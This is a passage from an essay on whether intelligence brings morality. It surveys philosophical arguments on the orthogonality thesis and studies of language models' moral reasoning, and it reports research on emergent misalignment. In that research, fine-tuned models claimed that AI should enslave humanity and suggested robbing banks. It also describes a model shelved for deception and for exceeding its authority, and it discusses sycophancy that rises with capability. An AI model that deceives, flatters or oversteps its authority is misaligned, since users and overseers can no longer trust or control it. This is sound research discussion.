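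Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs about right and wrong can motivate by themselves, the paperclip machine might want paperclips strongly enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or be built so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire. Bostrom says that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan superbly.

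The thesis is consistent with a machine that understands that killing people is wrong and doesn't care. It is also consistent with a machine that plans superbly but doesn't understand morality, and so doesn't know what is right. Either machine would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

### Could anyone build one?

Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, setting aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent.

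He starts with AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-maximizing agent, which works equally well whatever it is rewarded for, including making paperclips. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But we can imagine asking it to design a paperclip-making machine that could exist in our world. If it would succeed, such a machine is possible.

Armstrong then argues that if we could build a human-level AI at all, we could presumably give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. We could go beyond human goals by using threats. Somebody holding a gun to your head could make you do almost anything without changing your intelligence. Engineers could build the same kind of threat into an AI, with a simple component that counts paperclips and erases the rest of the system if the count falls too low.

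His argument about superintelligence relies on an "oracle", a machine that accurately answers questions about the likely results of any action. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle which plan would produce the most and then carry it out. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

Anyone who denies the thesis has to accept the strange conclusion that there is a goal no efficient machine could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build one. They also have to accept that the society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself. Yet if invincible aliens threatened to destroy a country unless it made paperclips, the country would probably make a great many. Armstrong also quotes an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

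These arguments make it hard to believe that high intelligence rules out bad goals in principle. They are less convincing about the most powerful machines. An oracle with a conscience might know how to turn the world into paperclips but refuse to explain, so Armstrong needs an oracle that will answer anybody, and his opponents may doubt that anyone could build one. Likewise, a hostage far cleverer than the gunman might find a way to disarm him. Armstrong says that his case for machines we could build falls short of proof, and that a committee of lesser AIs would fail to oversee a superintelligence that was "fantastically superhuman".

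### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Many people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument and claim that it relies on an ambiguity. The words in brackets show the kind of intelligence that they think each premise needs:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (General intelligence)
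2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Instrumental intelligence)
3. Therefore superintelligent AI threatens the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises when we read them this way. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Repairing the argument would require using one meaning throughout.

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. People can think about their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could one day ask whether this was a good use of her life, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of asking. Müller and Cannon say that defenders of the thesis would have to claim one of four things: that the machine couldn't reflect on its goals, could but wouldn't, would but would never revise them, or would revise them but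 not act on the revision. People sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly, so each claim would need a substantial new argument.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play the board game Go already beat every human, and they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A program could threaten us only if it took a wider view and realised, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a much better Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everybody to be sure of winning. They ask why it couldn't also think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.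 Müller and Cannon argue that if the machine can take a wide enough view to be dangerous, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it couldn't also question its goal.

They are right that we can't infer from a thesis about instrumental intelligence what a more general kind would do. This leaves a gap in the argument for danger, but it doesn't show that there is no danger. To prove that the paperclip machine would be safe, they would need to show that it would give up paperclips after reflecting, and its ability to reflect isn't enough to show that.

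They also consider whether the machine could see that its goal is wrong but lack the motivation to change it. They call this a possible repair that would need significant support, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be a threat at all. But the paperclip machine is strongly motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

### Why would it change its mind?

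The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He says a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, though he thinks it unclear how often. He also rules out its revising its goal and not acting on the new one, because a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve.

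The remaining claim is that the paperclip machine would reflect on its goal but not revise it. Suppose something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more.

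There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Bostrom mentions another exception. A machine that nobody trusts may miss out on good bargains, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had done so.

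Häggström also argues that the Go program could consider whether killing everybody would be bad, but might not conclude that it would. Intelligence helps us reject false ideas as well as discover true ones, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everybody is bad when the number of wins stays the same.

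This answer depends on an odd reading of "bad", since a machine that had read what people write would know that they mean something else by it. Häggström's argument is stronger when the machine uses other people's meanings. It could work out that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and would probably react as a true amoralist would, with "Yes, but so what".

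The weakest part of Häggström's case is the assumption that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. By this standard, any machine that changed its goal this way was never a paperclip maximiser, so we still need to know whether anybody could build one. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular.

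He suggests that people change their goals more easily because they are confused about what they want. That may be so, but people are the only general intelligences we know of, so this confusion doesn't prevent general intelligence.

### The argument from moral truth

If there are moral truths, the machine might discover them, and they might move it. Häggström sets out what this would require, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

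1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them, because moral judgements motivate whoever makes them (motivational internalism).
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be moral.

On this view, the paperclip machine would learn that killing people is wrong much as it learned calculus, and would stop. A blog post called *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends a similar argument, pointing out that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to understand mathematics and logic, which aren't facts about physical objects either. The post gives the thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but assigns it some probability, and concludes that it reduces the danger from AI without removing it.

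Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for us. If the moral truth is that we should create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might convert us into "hedonium", Bostrom's term for matter arranged to feel the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Häggström reports that Bostrom has proposed a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would become hedonium and we would keep the Milky Way.

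Two of the premises, moral realism and internalism, are quite popular. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65.35 per cent of the specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The figure for internalism was 41.18 per cent, while 44.80 per cent preferred the opposing view, externalism.

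If the same people answered both questions, the share who accept both premises could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. Multiplying the first two figures gives about 27 per cent, but that would be correct only if a philosopher's view on one question had no bearing on her view on the other. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests that the true figure is under 27. The link makes sense, because if the wrongness of killing is a fact like the height of a mountain, it is easier to see how somebody could know it and not care. The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable, and its count of internalists included everyone who accepts a version too weak to support the argument. All of these figures describe what philosophers believe, which isn't the same as the probability that they are right.

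### The professor who doesn't care

Dung first replies that critics such as Müller and Cannon misunderstand the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at saying what people ought to do, and might write outstanding papers on ethics. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to do what its papers recommended. In a short summary of his argument, Dung compares the superintelligence to someone who wants his football team to win. That person has a reason not to let anyone change his goal, because he might then join the other side, and his team would be more likely to lose.

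People seem to change their most basic goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be drives like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause. They are still hungry, but hunger no longer determines what they do. Dung's safer suggestion is that people and machines are very different, so intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they aren't in us.

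In his second reply, to the argument from moral truth, he accepts for the sake of argument the strongest form of internalism, which allows no exceptions. A professor of moral philosophy might lecture brilliantly on cruelty, give her students wise advice, and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong" or doesn't fully possess the concept.

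Internalists treat the paperclip machine in the same way. If it says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, they will conclude that it wasn't sincere. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting". Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and it cannot make a machine care.

Internalism holds that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated to act on it. So if knowing the moral truths involves making sincere judgements about them, a superintelligence that knows them must already have the right motivation, and the second premise contains most of what the argument was supposed to prove. If "knowing" requires only that the machine can answer moral questions correctly and explain the answers, the premise is plausible, but internalism no longer implies that the machine will be motivated to act on that knowledge.

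Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip machine may be neither. Others accept that stronger desires can defeat moral motivation, in which case the machine could be somewhat reluctant to do what it judges wrong and still do it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it strange that a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive us better, yet never use it to question its own goal. The blog post quotes him as saying, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He also argues that the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocre. However, many of the great scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, so their departure doesn't show that their intelligence gave them moral insight. Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved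 badly include Philipp Lenard, a Nazi who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

### Useful paperclips

Häggström and Dung both start with a machine that already has a settled goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), asks how the machine could have got that goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program directly. It leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips so flimsy they would snap in use, or paperclips made when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. The programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

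Learning a final goal seems impossible. You can learn that a route is bad by finding that it doesn't get you home. But to learn that a goal is bad, you seem to need a further goal that it fails to serve, and then that further goal would be the final one. Petersen suggests that a machine could fill in a vague goal by making all its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible. Its standard would be coherence, which he thinks is too formal to count as a goal.

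Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't mind future pain on Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this as evidence that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

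A machine can copy itself and alter its memories, so it has no clear boundary between its future self and a successor that shares its goals. Petersen thinks the boundary between the machine and its designers is also unclear. The machine would therefore see itself as continuing their project, and would consider why they wanted paperclips. It would then make *useful* paperclips, which requires that there be paper to clip and people to use them. Since the designers' goals aren't sharply separate from everyone else's either, it would try to reconcile the goals of all of us. Petersen says that this is plausibly ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be so good at it that it would be "superethical".

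The step back to the designers is the hardest to accept. A woman may know that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the family farm, and understand why they wanted that, without concluding that she ought to be a farmer. The machine could also settle its uncertainty about what counts as a paperclip in whichever way let it make the most, such as by counting tiny, flimsy ones, and still be coherent. Petersen himself mentions a similar worry about Caligula, who could seek to maximise suffering and still be consistent.

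Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30 per cent chance. It also wouldn't apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to program, such as making as many copies as possible of an object with an exactly specified alloy, shape and size. In *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), he calls the comfort offered by his earlier argument "pretty cold". The paper discusses Bostrom's idea of a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. Such a machine could learn a great deal about what it should do, and might avoid harming us in case the envelope forbade it, but it would care about the envelope only because its designers made it care.

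| | Would the paperclip machine understand that killing people is wrong? | What would it do? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bostrom** | It might or might not | It could go on making paperclips either way |
| **Müller and Cannon** | It could, if it were general enough to threaten us | It could question its goal and perhaps give it up |
| **Häggström** | Yes, in the sense that people give to "wrong" | It would keep its goal, unless changing it led to more paperclips |
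| **The argument from moral truth** | Yes | It would stop |
| **Dung** | It could answer every moral question correctly, though internalists would deny that it sincerely judged anything wrong | It could go on making paperclips |
| **Petersen** | Probably, if it had to learn its goal | It would make paperclips that people could use |

### Can a machine learn everything from any goal?

Dung thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis have focused on the wrong arguments. To undermine the thesis, they would have to show that a system can't have or acquire certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain final goals. Railton's account of how children learn might suggest a developmental requirement of this kind.

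Current machines give some evidence against it. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify what earns a reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can. Dung points out that engineers can train systems to excel at collecting almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare for them to learn from. Some systems trained on video games have become very good at pursuing a pointless goal, going round in circles for ever because that scores more than playing the game properly.

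But these are narrow skills, and Dung leaves it open whether a system could learn to handle the huge variety of real-world problems no matter what it was rewarded for. A machine rewarded only for making paperclips might never learn enough about people to outwit them. Perhaps only systems that seek knowledge for its own sake, or like working with others, could become generally intelligent. He also doubts whether his argument extends to systems trained in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals are. Some philosophers deny that systems trained only on labelled examples have goals at all.

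If broad abilities do require particular goals, those goals might not be moral ones. Curiosity is an obvious candidate, and a curious machine might dissect people to learn how they work. Even if a machine could become intelligent only by caring about others, somebody might be able to change its goals afterwards. Armstrong imagines taking an AI modelled on a devoted charity worker and replacing its goal of "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", though he admits that this is speculative. To rule this out, a critic would have to show that the machine needed to care about others to stay intelligent, not just to become intelligent.

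A more recent post, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to rank its options as better or worse, and that a kind of moral reasoning emerges from this. The paperclip machine would need to rank materials by how useful they are for making paperclips, but that is an evaluative judgement, not a moral one, and the post concedes that the final goal could remain unquestioned. It also speculates that giving a superintelligence a great variety of moral problems might slow down decisions that led to drastic action. That is a more practical hope, although a machine could consider a moral problem thoroughly and still choose to make paperclips.

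The question matters outside philosophy because people may trust a machine more just because it is intelligent. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals, and contrast it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is right, a hospital that replaced its queueing system with a more intelligent one would still have to find out what the new system was optimizing for.

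## What do language models show about capability and morality?

The hospital could at least test its new system before letting it run the queue. Researchers have given moral tests to dozens of language models, which learn to write by predicting mostly human-written text. More capable models are much better at recognising everyday wrongs, but they don't reliably behave better. A little extra training can make a capable model recommend robbing a bank.

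### Knowing more and behaving worse

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many tests of AI safety really measure general ability, so that a company could build a cleverer model and advertise it as a safer one. They checked this in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on twelve tests of ability, which covered such things as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
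2. They combined the twelve scores into one capability score, using the weights that spread the models out most. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models, which are models trained to hold a conversation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The capability score is a close relative of *g*, the factor that Charles Spearman found behind people's results on mental tests. The measure of agreement is also Spearman's:

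ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, the result is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Three of the safety tests concerned ethics. Ren and colleagues scored them so that a higher number always meant better answers or better behaviour.

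| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Whether a model recognises what people consider right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | How far a model avoids doing harm while playing text adventure games | −0.50 |
| **Sycophancy** | How far a model avoids repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, also correlate at about 0.82. So we can largely predict a model's score on ETHICS from its general ability. This supports the claim that intelligent systems are mostly good at telling right from wrong, at least in easy cases.

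The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to behave worse. In the adventure games, scores differed little between models, so the more capable ones were only slightly more harmful. The result for sycophancy is harder to dismiss. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.66, in models that hadn't yet had chat training. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come just from training chat models partly on ratings from people, who like to be agreed with. Perhaps a more capable model is better at working out what the user wants to hear.

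Ren and colleagues suggest that moral knowledge rises with capability and moral conduct doesn't, but they warn against relying on this distinction because they had only three tests and researchers often guess wrongly about what a test measures. For example, one test of social bias gives a model a passage about people from different groups and asks a question about it. Questions that the passage answers look like tests of prejudice but mostly measure reading comprehension, and scores on them correlate with capability at 0.77. When the passage leaves the answer open, a model can go wrong by falling back on a stereotype, and the correlation is −0.37.

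### Marking the reasoning instead of the answer

ETHICS mostly tests a model's verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked to show she cares. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty weighted criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them. A language model then used the criteria to grade the "thinking traces" in which newer models work through a problem before answering.

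The fourteen models did best at avoiding harmful recommendations, where they met 81 per cent of the criteria on average. They met only 48 per cent of the criteria for logical reasoning, which included explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. (These averages match the paper's results for individual models, but its text gives lower ones.) In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not recognise that students who lean on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in the next tournament, but a smaller OpenAI model did. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said in its thinking trace that it would give a balanced analysis but did not reach a practical suggestion.

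Scores on *MoReBench* correlated only weakly (between −0.25 and 0.22) with users' preferences and with tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Within a family of models, the largest never scored highest. This seems to contradict the result for ETHICS.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies compared different models. Ren and colleagues included some very weak ones, whereas every model in *MoReBench* was fairly capable. A narrower range of capability can weaken its correlation with other traits, just as height matters in basketball but is a poor predictor of scoring among professionals, who are nearly all tall. With only fourteen models, a correlation would also have to be above about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so *MoReBench* could easily have missed a moderate one.

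The marking also favours models that write at length, because a longer trace is more likely to include something on the list. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Some companies release only a summary of their models' thinking, which may have lowered those models' scores. Experts' 500-word examples of high-quality reasoning scored only about 0.54 out of 1, so a low score may reflect brevity rather than bad reasoning.

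*MoReBench* shows that once models are good at mathematics and programming, getting better at them doesn't guarantee better moral reasoning, though it doesn't show that moral reasoning is independent of intelligence. A hospital choosing between two leading systems couldn't rely on their results in mathematics competitions to tell which one reasons better about moral questions.

### Better than The Ethicist?

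People who read models' moral advice often rate it highly. Scientific American describes a study in which Christian Terwiesch and colleagues showed people recruited online, business students and a panel of academics and clergy advice from a chatbot and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. No group found either source significantly more useful. When they had to choose, the people recruited online picked the chatbot about 60 per cent of the time, and the other groups had no clear preference. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated a newer model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

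These results would have surprised people who worked with earlier models. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that early systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed unattainable. That changed when developers began training models to follow instructions.

But readers can judge only the advice in front of them. Fluent, considerate prose is persuasive, which Scientific American suggests may be part of the appeal. Anyone writing to an advice column has also already made some of the moral judgments, by noticing that there is a problem and choosing which facts to mention. In the overcrowded hospital, the system would have to identify the quiet woman in the corner as the one to worry about without being told.

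*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, criticises tests for relying on ready-made moral scenarios. On standard scenarios, leading models generally reasoned better than people with no training in ethics. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the untrained people. The models could discuss a moral consideration well once someone had pointed it out, but were worse at finding it themselves.

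### The right answer for the right reason

Haas and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Models are trained on most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with discussions of the answers. A model that gives the usual answer to the trolley problem may have worked it out or may be repeating its training data, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

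Researchers have proposed two kinds of test. Adversarial tests check whether a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons, and confirmatory tests look for positive evidence that it responds to the right reasons. Both need unfamiliar questions. One of their questions, according to UAB, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case unlikely to appear in most models' training data.

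The examiners would then change one detail at a time and see whether the answer changed when it should. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday. For the woman with sepsis and the man with the sprained wrist, the test might look like this:

| Change to the case | Should she still go first? |
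|---|---|
| They arrive on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Yes |
| The nurse mentions the man before the woman | Yes |
| The nurse asks an open question instead of offering two options | Yes |
| The man's heart stops | No |
| A doctor finds that she has a cold and not sepsis | Perhaps not, since he has waited longer |

A system that used her postcode would fail when the examiners changed her address. One that had learned the rule "sepsis goes first" would do well until the man's heart stopped.

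Current models often change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they could reply freely or had to choose from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise describes models as brittle and inconsistent when values conflict, and tests them on dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes fail. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested, unlike their human participants, were biased towards answering "no", so a user could reverse the advice by phrasing the question the opposite way.

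People are inconsistent too. Railton's students judged pulling a lever and pushing a man very differently, although both acts kill one person to save five. Philosophers can argue about whether the difference between the acts matters morally, but nobody thinks the format of a question changes whether an act is right.

Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the proposal, doesn't think any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. A model that passed every such test would at least respond to moral reasons in a stable way, which is most of what competence requires. Examiners would still have to decide which changes should matter, and cultures disagree about that. One country's hospitals might treat a patient's age as relevant, while another's forbid considering it. Haas and colleagues think each culture may need its own tests.

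None of these tests covers moral motivation, so the hospital system with the complaints setting could pass them all.

### Insecure code and robbing banks

Striking evidence about conduct comes from an unexpected result of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with a reply whose code contained an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics.

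The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious, while the original model gave almost no such answers. They called this emergent misalignment, because the model departed from what its developers wanted in ways nobody had trained into it.

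In a control experiment, the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same sort of code, but the bad behaviour didn't spread, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The behaviour had apparently spread because the original examples showed an assistant quietly betraying somebody who had asked for help.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each set made the model broadly misaligned to a similar degree. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice first listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training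 on subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than training on ridiculous ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

Wang and colleagues found that a model called o3-mini also became misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for inaccurate answers. They showed it no examples of such answers, so the only information it received was a score. Its misalignment therefore can't be explained by malice in the examples, as the fine-tuned model's might be. A language model had written that model's examples after being told to give bad answers, and the fine-tuned model might have picked up some hidden trace of that instruction.

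### Why does it spread?

Wang and colleagues explain this as the model learning to play a different character. A language model is trained on text by and about all sorts of people, and it can write like most of them. Scientific American mentions this as an advantage of chatbots, because one system can give ethical advice from several points of view. Developers normally train the model to write as a helpful assistant. If new training examples show an assistant giving harmful advice, the model can match them by writing as the sort of character who would give it, and such a character would also have nasty views on other subjects.

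To look for these characters, the researchers analysed the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks the activity down into features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular sort of text. Of about 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The one that best distinguished misaligned models from normal ones responded to toxic characters. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the original GPT-4o became misaligned without further training, and when they weakened it, the misaligned models behaved better. Some of the o3-mini models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their thinking.

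In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such characters come from. In four models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, they found that bad training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to being an assistant. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web pages like those used to train models for the text most closely connected with these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

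Railton's students inferred a roommate's whole character from one act. The fine-tuned model apparently makes the same kind of inference from its examples and then continues in that character.

The character explanation also fits findings by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The damage was broad but uneven, and how the model's network responded to a question before the narrow training partly predicted whether its answer would go wrong afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without the wider harm, but found no strong example. The associations that spread the damage seem to exist before the narrow training begins.

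### How robust is the effect?

Attempts to produce emergent misalignment sometimes fail. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice. Ordinary conversations made up half of the training examples. Only one model became significantly misaligned, with about 18 per cent of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that even natural, human-written examples caused broad misalignment only under certain conditions, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

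*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments produced misalignment, which a few good examples then seemed to reverse almost at once. But most of this apparent reversal came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found little evidence of a stable internal change and suggest that the effect may partly reflect quirks of the data and the tests.

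These results make it risky to quote a single rate or say how permanent the change is. The effect still occurs, and *An Emergent Mirage* also reproduced it. For the question of whether intelligence requires morality, it is enough that narrow training *can* make a capable model broadly malicious.

### Evidence for both sides

People who think intelligence and morality belong together can point out that changing one of a model's values can change others. After GPT-4o learned to give bad advice about cars, it also recommended counterfeiting, which nobody had trained it to do. Even training on wrong answers in mathematics had this effect. This might suggest that caring about truth and caring about people go together, as Brian Cantwell Smith thought.

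The control experiment with the security class points to a different explanation. It is morally wrong for a tutor to deliberately give a pupil wrong answers in any subject, so the mathematics examples contained a moral failing as well as intellectual ones. Showing that error alone corrupts a model would require examples of honest mistakes by an assistant trying to help.

Coherence also doesn't favour good values over bad ones. A model that takes on one vice seems to acquire related vices, which may be just as coherent as the helpful assistant's virtues. A villain's beliefs and aims can fit together too, which is a problem for Petersen's hope that making a superintelligence's beliefs and aims coherent would lead it towards ethics.

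However, the same experiments also support the orthogonality thesis, because the misaligned models remained capable. They wrote fluent answers and understood the questions well enough to give harmful replies. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o behave much worse by strengthening the toxic feature, which didn't erase anything the model had learned about ethics. They also stopped a model trained on insecure code from misbehaving by training it on about 200 harmless examples. That is too few to teach ethics from scratch, so the model had presumably kept its moral knowledge and stopped using it, though the findings about answer length are a reason for caution.

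Emergent misalignment also bears on the developmental claim, because it is a small, crude version of Armstrong's idea of replacing a charitable AI's goal. Even if GPT-4o could become capable only by learning a great deal about human decency, it didn't have to keep behaving decently to remain capable.

These models are very different from the paperclip machine, however. A model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time gives acceptable ones the rest of the time, and it is doubtful that it has a final goal. The experiments also suggest that some minds are easier to make than others. Even if almost any goal is possible, training a language model to misbehave seems to produce a familiar kind of villain, and nobody has accidentally produced a model that cares only about paperclips.

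Models can behave badly even when developers haven't trained them on bad advice. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in these tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authority. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at complex tasks. One model can't establish a trend, but in this case greater capability didn't bring better conduct.

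### What would intelligence produce by itself?

It is difficult to draw conclusions about intelligence itself from these models because they learned from human writing. People's moral opinions appear throughout that writing, in novels, court reports and everyday arguments. A system that predicts such text well has to learn a lot about what people approve of, whether or not intelligence requires that knowledge. *MoReBench* found that models reason better in the style of Kant or the utilitarians than in the style of some other schools, and suggests that this may be because academic writing discusses those two so often.

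Developers then train the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to poison a reservoir shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that a clever machine would have reached the same view without that training. If later models behave perfectly, that may only mean that developers have become better at training them.

The same caution applies to bad behaviour. The villains that Vetter and colleagues traced came from people's stories, and a machine that had never read such stories might not become a villain. It might have no attitude to people at all. A malicious chatbot is still a good example of a system that is intelligent but not moral, but a defender of the orthogonality thesis shouldn't treat it as representative of intelligence without morality.

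A better experiment would train a general intelligence on material with no moral content, without teaching it how to behave. Such material is hard to imagine, because even a physics textbook tells students not to look at the Sun. The nearest existing case is a Go program that learns entirely by playing against itself. It learns nothing about morality or anything else outside Go.

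## Should a definition of general intelligence include moral judgement?

A program that learns Go by playing against itself can beat every human at the game, but nobody calls it generally intelligent. People disagree about what else a machine would have to do to qualify. Of five prominent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), only one includes a moral test, and a machine that failed only that test would still score 98 per cent.

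### Five definitions of AGI

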